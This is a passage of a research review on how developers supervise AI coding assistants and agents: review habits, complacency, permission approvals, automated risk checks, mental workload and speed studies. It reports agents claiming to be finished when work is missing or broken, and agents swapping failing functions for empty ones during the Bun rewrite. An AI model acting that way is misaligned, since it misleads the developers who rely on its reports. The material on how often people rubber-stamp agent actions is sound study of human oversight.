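| Approve mainly once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Block approval if a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
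| Approve but note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Reviewers said they would use tests more often on AI-authored code but were less willing to treat them as sufficient. Their reluctance makes sense if the AI also wrote the tests. A model that wrongly treats back-to-back meetings as a clash may write a test that expects one, and the incorrect code will pass. Among the 158 people who explained why AI-authored requests were harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't, and 27% mentioned the size of the changes.

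Reviewers, then, trust their own reasoning most, but fluency would distort that reasoning too. Their decisions also may not match the standards they describe. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject code changes. Labelling a change as human or AI work had no clear effect. When the code was more complex, developers accepted more of the incorrect changes. Reviewers who say they are suspicious of AI code may still let errors through when the code is hard to follow.

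### Does checking lapse with exposure?

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a generally reliable system too little. According to Bappy and colleagues, people tend to trust automated output, and the more often a tool is right, the stronger this tendency grows and the harder its occasional failures are to notice. A run of clean checks is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If 2% of suggestions contain a serious error, a developer who checks 50 of them has a 36% chance of finding none (0.98⁵⁰), even if she never misses an error. If she then stops checking, she no longer learns how often the tool fails.

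Developers are complacent when they cut back on checking more than the error rate justifies. As tools improve, the error rate p falls and fewer checks are needed under the stopping rule, so checking less isn't complacent in itself. To identify complacency, researchers need to know both the error rate and how much developers check.

Reviewers seem to check coding agents' work less closely over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public GitHub projects during 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because approval of human-authored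 requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

But the agents received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of how good the agents' code was. Review comments tend to ask for changes, so a reviewer who finds less to object to will approve more and comment less. Approval of human work might have fallen because developers gave the easy changes to agents and kept the harder ones.

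Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, used the same collection of agent pull requests but compared 669 developers in 103 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but she found the same changes among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity.

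Her method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose the share of reviews without any comment rises from 40% to 55% in projects that adopt agents, and from 42% to 56% in projects that don't. In a before-and-after study, the estimated effect of agents would be 15 percentage points. With difference-in-differences, it is only 15 − 14 = 1 point, assuming both groups would have changed by the same amount without agents.

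Awan concludes that the decline in review reflects a wider trend. The only large change she links to agents is that pull-request descriptions became 77% longer, though testing also improved a little. Longer descriptions don't necessarily mean more effort, since AI tools can write those too.

Her result is good evidence that the arrival of agents didn't cause the whole decline, but it doesn't rule out AI in general as a cause. Developers in the comparison repositories may well have used chat assistants or code completion, which leave few traces. If those tools also make reviewers more permissive, the subtraction removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. Awan's study also doesn't directly contradict Yu and colleagues', because she compared projects with and without agents, while they compared agent and human work within the same projects. Their findings on review speed do conflict,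 however. The typical wait for a review in Yu and colleagues' data rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

A heavier workload could make reviews less thorough even if no reviewer becomes complacent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a software company with 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have done the same amount of careful reviewing, spread over far more code. The company did not later undo a larger share of changes, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed.

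None of these records can show whether reviewers were paying attention. A reviewer who approves a change after two minutes without comment may have read five familiar lines carefully, or read nothing. A 13-hour wait may only mean that the change sat in a queue. To find out whether checking lapses, researchers would have to plant a constant number of known errors in the code and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them as they gain experience with the tool. Eye tracking like Tang and colleagues' could then help separate the errors that reviewers never looked at from those they looked at but failed to recognise.

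## What changes when an agent does the work over many steps?

With code completion, Ana can look at each piece of code before the next one arrives. A coding agent may take dozens of steps before she looks at anything. Each step builds on earlier ones, so a wrong assumption near the start can affect everything after it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how much developers now hand over to agents. The company used an AI model to classify about 400,000 sessions with its own agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each request led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change. These shares depend on which decisions the model identified,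 and it may have missed choices that neither the user nor the agent mentioned.

### From instruction to merge

Suppose Ana tells an agent to "stop people double-booking rooms". Before she merges the result, she has to supervise the agent at about six points.

| Point in the task | What Ana does | What she has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions | Chooses which files and commands the agent may use without asking | What could go wrong, and whether she would notice |
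| Agreeing a plan | Reads and corrects the agent's proposed steps | Whether she knows what she wants, and whether the plan covers it |
| Watching progress | Glances at the agent's log while doing other work | Whether the agent is still on course, and when to step in |
| Answering approval requests | Allows or refuses a command that changes the booking database | Whether she understands what the command will do |
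| Reviewing the result | Reads changes to six files and their tests | Whether she understands them well enough to merge |
| Resuming | Comes back after lunch, or switches between two agents | What she still remembers, and what has changed since |

Setting permissions and agreeing on a plan are mostly planning. Watching progress and answering requests require monitoring and quick control, and reviewing the result requires evaluation. Resuming requires all of these, because Ana has to work out where she is in the task before deciding what to do next.

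*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) looks most closely at how developers handle these points. The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. They identified four forms of oversight: control set in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards. The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so this division partly reflects the questions.

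### Before the agent starts

Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a long time configuring their agents. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly improved a file of standing instructions about the project. Others used the default settings.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* also found that developers differ in how much autonomy they give agents. Its survey drew 203 responses in August and September 2026 through social media and Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. All the respondents used coding agents, half of them daily. They rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for only 2%. Developers' general habits therefore seem to matter more than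 the type of activity, though most of the variation is unexplained.

Planning with the agent lets developers correct a misunderstanding before it spreads through the code. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one. Participants also split work into pieces they could test separately. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched two developers who had built plans of about 70 steps with their agents but let them carry out no more than six steps at a time.

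### While the agent works

Participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched their agents work. Most never sought out an agent's reasoning, and they relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect this was because participants handed over small tasks that finished quickly. In the survey a year later, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, though "watching" could mean anything from a glance to close attention.

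The survey respondents intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. To notice that an agent is off course, Ana has to keep her own goal in mind while the agent takes many steps that look reasonable.

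She also has to decide what to do when she has doubts about a run. Some participants in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found that correcting an agent in the middle of a run didn't work well, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Restarting wastes the work the agent has done so far, which could be five minutes' worth or two hours' worth. Watching is therefore most useful on long runs, although these are also the most tedious to watch.

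Developers seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in Anthropic's data, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

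That explanation is plausible, but people who dislike working this way may give up long before their 750th session. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. And the interruption rate doesn't measure whether users stepped in at the right moments.

### Answering approval requests

Suppose the agent asks Ana for permission to run a command that deletes clashing bookings from the live database. She has to predict the command's effects while she is busy with other work. If she predicts wrongly, reviewing the code later may not reveal the mistake, because the deletion leaves no trace in the code.

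In the survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code and 67% among the rest, which is not a clear difference. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

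When an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files, 21% of developers often approved the request without much thought. That is harder to defend than doing so for a familiar, harmless command, which can be sensible.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. The company suggests that many people approve requests by reflex. The 97% is weak evidence of that, because if one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% and someone who approved everything would approve 100%. The higher rejection rate for plans could have other explanations, since plans give people more to disagree with and users may reject one only to request a small change.

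During a coding study, Anthropic researchers replaced one of the permission requests shown to each of 1,053 paid testers with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who approved requests fastest may also have seen the most of them.

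Anthropic used these results to justify a change to Claude Code. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its subscription plans have by default used an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky. In the experiment, this check blocked 89% of the same commands. It removes most of the requests, but Ana still has to decide when to rely on it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

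### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants talked about reviewing the finished work more than any other form of oversight. They found it hard because they hadn't written the code and there was so much of it. When they asked for a correction, they often felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. To cope, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. If the plan looked right, they assumed the code was right too.
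- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries, the names and inputs of new functions, or diagrams that they had asked the agent to draw.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, he said, and "they looked legit".

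The first three shortcuts can save a lot of effort if plans, tests and summaries usually reveal errors, which they don't always do. In the survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

Trusting the agent is riskier in areas the developer doesn't know well, because they may not recognise a mistake even if they read every line. Another participant gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Similar answers are useful evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but both may misinterpret an unclear request in the same way.

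The interviews show that developers use these shortcuts, but not how often, or how many errors get through as a result.

### Picking up where one left off

An agent can keep working while Ana is in a meeting. When she comes back, she has to compare what she remembers with what the agent has done since. If she runs two agents at once, she has to do this every time she switches between them.

In the survey, 58% of developers found tracking changes across files, sessions or agents very or extremely demanding. Agents also lose context, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. 37% of respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused, and 25% often lost progress when the agent's context reset unexpectedly. Better interfaces and agent memory might help with both problems.

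Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks tended to agree slightly more (ρ = 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Divided attention may lead people to accept code they don't understand, but struggling to understand the code could equally make monitoring feel harder.

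### Less work, but demanding work

In the same survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, and 72% said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. Yet 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 57% said the same of dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete. Of the 128 developers who found at least five of the ten supervision activities this demanding, 101 (79%) also said agents reduced their workload.

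Supervising an agent can be more demanding than writing code by hand and still lower a developer's total workload, because workload adds up over the whole task and supervising may take less time. Suppose Ana could spend two hours writing a feature by hand at an effort of 4 out of 10, or 40 minutes supervising an agent at an effort of 8. Multiplying minutes by effort gives 480 for writing and 320 for supervising, so supervising is twice as intense but takes a third less effort in total.

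The question about whether agents reduced workload also required developers to compare working with and without them. Developers could rate how demanding a supervision activity was without comparing it with anything. Reading unfamiliar code was hard long before AI tools wrote any of it, and the survey can't show whether agents' code is harder to review than a colleague's.

Some of the saving may also come from developers skipping supervision. Developers who merge code without fully understanding it have a lighter workload that day, but may have to understand it later, when something breaks. All these answers are developers' own impressions, which may be wrong.

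### Vibe coding and controlled use

In February 2025 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the term "vibe coding" for a style of programming in which he accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the AI until things worked. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) studied this practice by analysing five online videos, about eight and a half hours in total, in which four programmers described their work as vibe coding.

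The four programmers read more of the code than Karpathy's description suggests, but not line by line. They looked at how much code had changed, checked that a few important names were right, and ran the application. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds. They also fixed some things by hand and used their programming knowledge to track down errors. None was a beginner, so the videos can't show how people who can't read code manage.

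In another video that Sarkar and Drosos watched, a programmer wanted exchange rates for a range of past dates but asked only for "historical" rates. The AI built a feature that looked up a single date, and the programmer accepted it. When the programmer later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the application, the new code still fetched only one date, which the programmer blamed on the earlier choice. Accepting something that is nearly right can be quick at first but make later steps harder.

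Huang and colleagues describe developers working much more carefully. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of professional experience work on their own tasks for 45 minutes each, and surveyed 99 others. Nine of the 13, all working within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three were doing unfamiliar work and didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions closely and tested the results. The last developer used the agent only to explain a system and wrote the code himself.

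The claim in the paper's title that professionals "don't vibe" is a little too strong. Developers reviewed code most thoroughly when they knew the subject well, which is consistent with their taking a shortcut in unfamiliar areas by trusting agents. They also knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The two studies observed different work as well as different people. Three of the four programmers in the videos were building or extending their own applications, and all four had an audience to entertain. Eight of Huang and colleagues' 13 participants were working on projects for their jobs. The same person might skim a prototype and read every line of a payment system. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that one developer approved every line in serious work, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations.

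Still, developers don't always supervise agents more closely when the stakes are higher. In the survey of 203 developers, for six of the seven types of action, those working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the others.

### A million lines in 11 days

Sometimes an agent produces more code than its supervisor can read. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude agents to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner was the only engineer running the agents, up to 64 at a time, and after 11 days he merged the result, which added 1,009,272 lines.

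To read every line in those 11 days, he would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night. At an assumed rate of 500 lines an hour, reading them once would take about 2,020 hours, or 50 weeks at 40 hours a week. Comparing each line with the original would take longer.

Sumner relied mainly on three other kinds of evidence. The first was Bun's existing tests, which could run on both versions because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. On one operating system, the suite ran about 60,000 tests containing 1.4 million checks. The second was AI review, in which at least two agents looked for faults in each piece of work, separately from the agent that wrote it. The third was his own sampling: he read a lot of the code beside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences.

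He also supervised the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Some functions wouldn't compile, and agents replaced them with empty ones. Instead of repairing each function by hand, he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a debugging check that Rust removes from the released version, so the program worked in debugging builds but failed in the release. A reviewer quickly comparing the two versions side by side could easily have missed it.

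Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used a model the company had not yet released. The job also suited this kind of supervision unusually well, because the old program defined the correct behavior and a large set of tests could check for it. Ana's booking feature has no earlier version to match. If neither she nor the agent has accounted for two people booking the same room at once, the tests probably won't cover it, and an AI reviewer will catch the problem only if it identifies the case independently.

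## Does AI assistance reduce mental effort or move it elsewhere?

Most of the 203 coding-agent users surveyed in 2026 said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required, but they were reporting a general impression. Other researchers have measured effort task by task, using questionnaires, reaction times, brain and eye signals, and records of what people do on screen.

### What the measures capture

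The most common questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA-TLX. People use it to rate a task they have just finished for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they did. They report their experience directly, but can only report effort they noticed and remember.

A detection-response task measures mental load while a person works. The person presses a button whenever they feel a small vibration, and they tend to respond more slowly when the main task takes more of their attention. Researchers have mostly used this method to study distracted driving.

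| Measure | What it captures | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | How demanding the person thinks the task was | Mood; how the person uses the scale; whether the task ended well |
| Reaction time to a second task | How much attention the main task leaves free | Busy hands, for example while typing |
| Theta/alpha ratio | Slower brain waves (4–8 Hz) relative to faster ones (8–12 Hz), a ratio that tends to rise with mental effort | Muscle movement; electrical noise |
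| Blink rate | Visual concentration, because people blink less when reading something demanding | Time spent waiting or looking away |
| Skin conductance and heart rhythm | Bodily arousal | Stress; movement; heat |
| Behavioural traces | Failed runs, edits, pauses and switches between windows | Skill; habits; interruptions |

All of these measures reflect total load rather than metacognitive demand alone. Suppose Ana is slow to notice a vibration while reading an AI's explanation of her booking code. She may be following a complicated loop, reading a long explanation, or wondering whether she understands the loop well enough to judge the explanation. Only the last is metacognitive, but any of the three could cause the same delay.

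Researchers could estimate the effort of judging an explanation by giving two groups the same code and explanation, and telling only one group that an expert had confirmed the explanation. Any extra mental load in the other group would come mostly from having to judge it, though some of that judging would be ordinary thinking about code.

### Reading code with AI

The best evidence that AI can add to mental load comes from an experiment on reading code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 computer science students six short Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines. For three of the programs, the students could ask Gemini, a chat assistant, about the code on a second screen. After reading each program, they took a four-question quiz without AI but with the code still in view, then filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. During the reading and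 the quiz, a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and each time they pressed a button on their thumb.

Students responded 11.2% more slowly in the tasks with AI. White and colleagues analysed the base-2 logarithm of each reaction time, because a few very slow responses skewed the raw times. AI added 0.1536 on this scale, which is equivalent to multiplying reaction times by 2^0.1536 ≈ 1.112. A student who responds in 400 milliseconds without AI would take about 445 with it. Nobody knows how much effort a given delay represents, so the students did not necessarily work 11.2% harder.

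Reactions were 12.7% slower when students read code with AI, and still 6.93% slower during the quiz, when nobody had AI. White and colleagues suggest that students using AI had built less of a mental model of the code while reading, so they had to finish building it during the quiz. Some of the students' comments fit this. About a quarter described letting the AI's explanations replace reading the code. But students may also have been more tired after using AI, or still comparing the code with an explanation they half remembered.

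Students' workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.18). White and colleagues conclude that students didn't notice the extra effort. The paper's title goes a little further than this result, because the students didn't rate the tasks with AI as clearly easier either.

The comparison between reaction times and workload ratings is also uneven. Each student provided about 400 usable reaction times but only six ratings, so a small difference would have been much harder to detect in the ratings. Students also gave their ratings right after the quiz, which they always took without AI, so they may have been thinking mainly of the quiz.

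More effort could be worthwhile if it led to better understanding, but quiz scores averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without. Students got full marks on half of the tasks with AI and 58% of those without, which left little room for improvement, so AI might still help with harder code. White and colleagues found no evidence of a benefit, which they caution does not show that there is none.

The students came from two courses at one university, and half of them never or rarely used language models. The statistical model let average reaction time vary by student but assumed that AI slowed everyone by the same proportion. With only 20 people, this assumption probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Part of the slowdown may also have come from using a second screen. A third condition, with a human-written explanation on that screen, would show how much of the slowdown was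 due to AI.

### Writing code with AI

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the opposite effect when students wrote code. Sixty computer science students in Italy and Denmark each did two 20-minute Java tasks, one with ChatGPT (the 4o-mini model) and one without. They worked mainly from diagrams, which made it harder to paste the whole task into the chat.

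Students had a lower theta/alpha ratio when they used AI, and on the second task those with AI blinked more than those without. Burelli and colleagues interpret both differences as signs that students were less mentally engaged because they had handed some of the work to the AI.

But the two groups never differed on both signals in the same task. On the first task, students with AI had a lower theta/alpha ratio but blinked about as often as the others. On the second, they blinked more but had a similar ratio. The other eight signals, including heart rhythm and skin conductance, showed no significant difference on either task. The differences in ratio and blinking were also small. AI use and task order together explained about 2% of the variation in the theta/alpha ratio, and AI use explained about 7% of the variation in blinking on the second task.

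Waiting could explain some of this. Students who use a chat assistant spend part of their time waiting for answers, and they may blink more and think less while they wait. An average over the whole task can't separate easier work from more frequent pauses.

It's also unclear whether AI reduced the effort needed to finish a program. Every student used the full 20 minutes in both conditions, and none produced a program that compiled and passed the researchers' tests. Burelli and colleagues instead graded how much of each solution was correct.

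They also recorded the skin conductance of 34 students. Skin conductance was related to how well the students did when they worked without AI, but not when they used AI. A signal that tracks difficulty when people code alone may therefore be of little use for studying AI-assisted work.

### Could the type of task explain the difference?

Students in White and colleagues' study still had to understand the code because they would be quizzed on it. Asking Gemini questions and checking its answers added to that work. Students in Burelli and colleagues' study could let ChatGPT write some of the code. AI lowers the total load only if it removes more work than it adds, which seems more likely for writing code than for reading it.

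AI can both remove and add work within the same coding task. In the experiment in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), coding by hand made up 99.3% of implementation activity without AI and 48.2% with it. Participants with AI got through the early stages faster and had more time left for verification and debugging. Sixteen let the AI write the code, and 11 of them then checked by hand that it was good and followed the approach they had in mind. If AI saves effort in writing and adds some in checking, mental load should fall while the AI writes and rise again during review. Burelli and colleagues compared whole tasks, so their results would not show this pattern.

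But the two experiments also differed in screen setup and in the students' experience with AI. White and colleagues' students had Gemini on a separate screen, and many had little experience with such tools. Burelli and colleagues' students had ChatGPT beside their code, and 82% of them used AI daily. Using an unfamiliar tool on another screen could easily add mental load, whatever the task.

The measures may also capture different things. A slow reaction shows that a person had little attention to spare at that moment, while the theta/alpha ratio is meant to measure how hard they are working to hold and process information. Someone who keeps glancing between code and chat might react slowly without thinking hard about either.

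Researchers could test these explanations by having the same people read and write code, with and without AI, while recording their reaction times and theta/alpha ratios. If the type of task matters most, AI should increase load during reading and reduce it during writing on both measures. If the difference lies in the measures, AI should slow reactions and lower the theta/alpha ratio in both tasks. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (2025) proposes a related study that would record professional developers' brain activity, eye movements and NASA-TLX ratings with and without AI.

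For now, the type of task is a plausible explanation that nobody has tested directly.

### Verification load and fatigue

An AI tool might make each task easier and still leave people tired after several of them. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Help Hurts*, with 60 participants and three Python tasks. They compared working without AI to working with inline suggestions, a chat, or a structured form of prompting. All three AI conditions used the same model, so differences between them should come from the interface.

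AI reduced workload, sped up the work and made the results more correct, with trade-offs that differed by interface, according to a review of the paper on the CHI 2026 map, a site that covers papers from a major human-computer interaction conference. This fits the idea that AI lowers the load of writing code. But stress and fatigue increased during the tasks, and Fan and colleagues traced part of the increase to checking and repairing code.

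They measured this work with an index of verification load, which combines five things that a computer can record:

- failures
- the time until the code first compiles
- churn, or how much code the person changes again
- pauses
- switches, for example between the chat and the editor

Suppose Ana gets a booking function from a chat assistant, runs it, sees it fail twice, rewrites half of it and goes back to the chat five times. She would have a high verification load even if she told a researcher the task was easy. Fan and colleagues designed the index so they could calculate it in every condition, including for people without AI. This makes the conditions comparable, but the index can't measure only the checking of AI output, because people who write code by hand also have failed runs, pause and rewrite. A pause may also mean careful reading, confusion or a distraction.

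Fan and colleagues found that verification load partially mediated the increase in stress and fatigue, meaning that some of the increase, but not all of it, appeared to occur through verification load. As an invented example, suppose fatigue rises by 10 points more under one condition than another. If the gap shrinks to 6 points once the analysis accounts for verification load, the other 4 points appear to occur through it.

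This is evidence, but not proof, that checking and repair contribute to fatigue. Researchers can test what an interface causes by assigning people to it, but they didn't assign people a verification load. Someone who is already tired may pause more and make more failed attempts, so fatigue could raise the index rather than result from what it measures. A task that someone finds unusually hard could also increase both.

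A stronger test would vary the amount of checking directly, for example by giving half the participants reliable test results for the same generated code. If checking causes fatigue, that half should end the session less tired. Some evidence suggests that such help reduces mental load during a task, since participants in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reported a lower load when the AI supplied tests along with its code. Fan and colleagues' tasks were also short and, apart from a small follow-up the next day, took place in one session, so their results can't show whether people adapt or wear out after a month.

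### What professionals report

Studies of professionals cover longer periods and real work, but give researchers less control. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) followed 21 developers at two SAP offices for four days in 2025. The developers recorded each task and whether they used AI for it, and rated how mentally demanding it was on a seven-point scale.

Participants rated tasks with AI about one point higher than tasks without it, after the researchers accounted for task type and duration. That difference is large compared with the other effects. Development work rated about 0.6 points higher than meetings and other collaborative work, and an extra hour on a task added about 0.4 points.

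Yet the same developers tended to agree that working with AI took less mental effort than working without it. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues point out that overall impressions can differ from ratings of particular tasks, partly because people remember some events better than others. General impressions of AI can also be wrong. In a trial by the research organisation METR, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

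But both answers could also be right if developers use AI for their harder tasks. Suppose Ana would rate a difficult bug 6 without AI and 5 with it, and a routine form 3 without AI. If she uses AI only for the bug, she rates her task with AI 5 and her task without it 3, even though AI made the bug easier. The category "development work" is too broad to correct for this.

Another part of the SAP study supports this explanation. In sessions where the researchers set the tasks, developers reported a lower workload with GitHub Copilot when they used it in a way that suited the task. Researchers could settle the question for everyday work by randomly assigning which tasks each developer does with AI.

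The SAP developers also wore wristbands that recorded their heart rhythm, skin conductance and skin temperature. Of 11 signals, only the variability of skin temperature helped to explain the ratings, and it explained only about 1.4% of their variation, so a wristband can't yet replace asking developers how hard they are working.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. AI helped mostly with routine work, such as boilerplate, repetitive structures and small functions. Some also found it easier to look up syntax or understand an error message.

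Over the six months, the balance of engineers' time moved modestly from creating code towards reviewing, testing and debugging it. The shift was clear only when the researchers compared the two groups of activities, and only 20% of the engineers reported spending both less time creating code and more time checking it. Vella and Blincoe call directing, evaluating and correcting AI "supervisory engineering work". This includes shaping the output before and while the AI produces it.

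Engineers in the two surveys consistently felt more productive with AI, but their experience of the work got worse, especially their mental load and their ability to concentrate without interruption. AI may not be the whole reason. Most had changed which tools they used in those six months, and the average number of tools had risen from 1.9 to 2.9, so some of the strain may have come from learning the tools and switching between them. Vella and Blincoe also had no comparison group of engineers who didn't use AI.

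Being responsible for the result also adds strain. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners said they put extra effort into checking, questioning and justifying AI output because they would have to answer for it. One said that AI "hasn't eased my cognitive load" and described going through results line by line. Interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest why a developer might find the same generated code tiring at work and easy in a personal project.

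The same person gave another reason for working harder: "you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more". According to Scientific American, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that employees at a US technology company took on more tasks and worked faster and for longer hours after adopting AI, although the company hadn't told them to use it. Some wrote prompts during lunch and breaks, and found their free moments less refreshing. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), which reproduces part of a *Harvard Business Review* article, links some patterns of AI use to mental fatigue and others to less burnout. Both sources cover employees in general, not only developers.

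In the earlier example, supervising an agent for 40 minutes took Ana a third less effort than writing the feature by hand in two hours. If she stops after one feature, the agent has saved her effort. If she uses the full two hours to supervise three features, her total effort is twice that of writing one by hand, so she is probably more tired even though each feature took less effort.

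## How well do developers judge their own speed, code and understanding?

In a study by White and colleagues, students reacted more slowly when they used AI but didn't rate the work as more demanding. Developers also have to judge how fast they are with AI, how good the code is and how well they understand it. They can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Ana may correctly believe that an agent built her booking feature faster than she could have, wrongly believe that the feature is secure, and not know whether she could change it next month without help.

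### Speed in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested how well developers judge their own speed in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. They then had a 50% chance of being allowed to use AI for that task. When allowed, they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent.

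Developers in one study forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The developers misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI. They hadn't mistaken how long it took with AI, because the researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers reported themselves. Ana can time herself at 119 minutes with AI, but she does each task only once, so she never sees that it would have taken 100 minutes without it. Tasks also vary so much in length that a 19% difference is hard to notice from one to the next.

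The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. A correlation stays the same if every forecast is too low by the same proportion, so developers can rank their tasks well and still misjudge how AI affects the time they all take, which resembles good resolution with poor calibration.

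The developers may have started with high expectations and learned little from experience that could correct them. Others shared those expectations: 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts predicted even larger savings of 39% and 38%. The developers may also have mistaken ease for speed, but that would not explain the experts' predictions, since the experts did none of the tasks. Some developers did say that AI took less effort, and screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and sitting idle.

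The slowdown finding is now dated. It applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers working on code they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues found that developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best, and thought AI might already be speeding up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Speed since then

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with anything from a large saving to a 9% slowdown.

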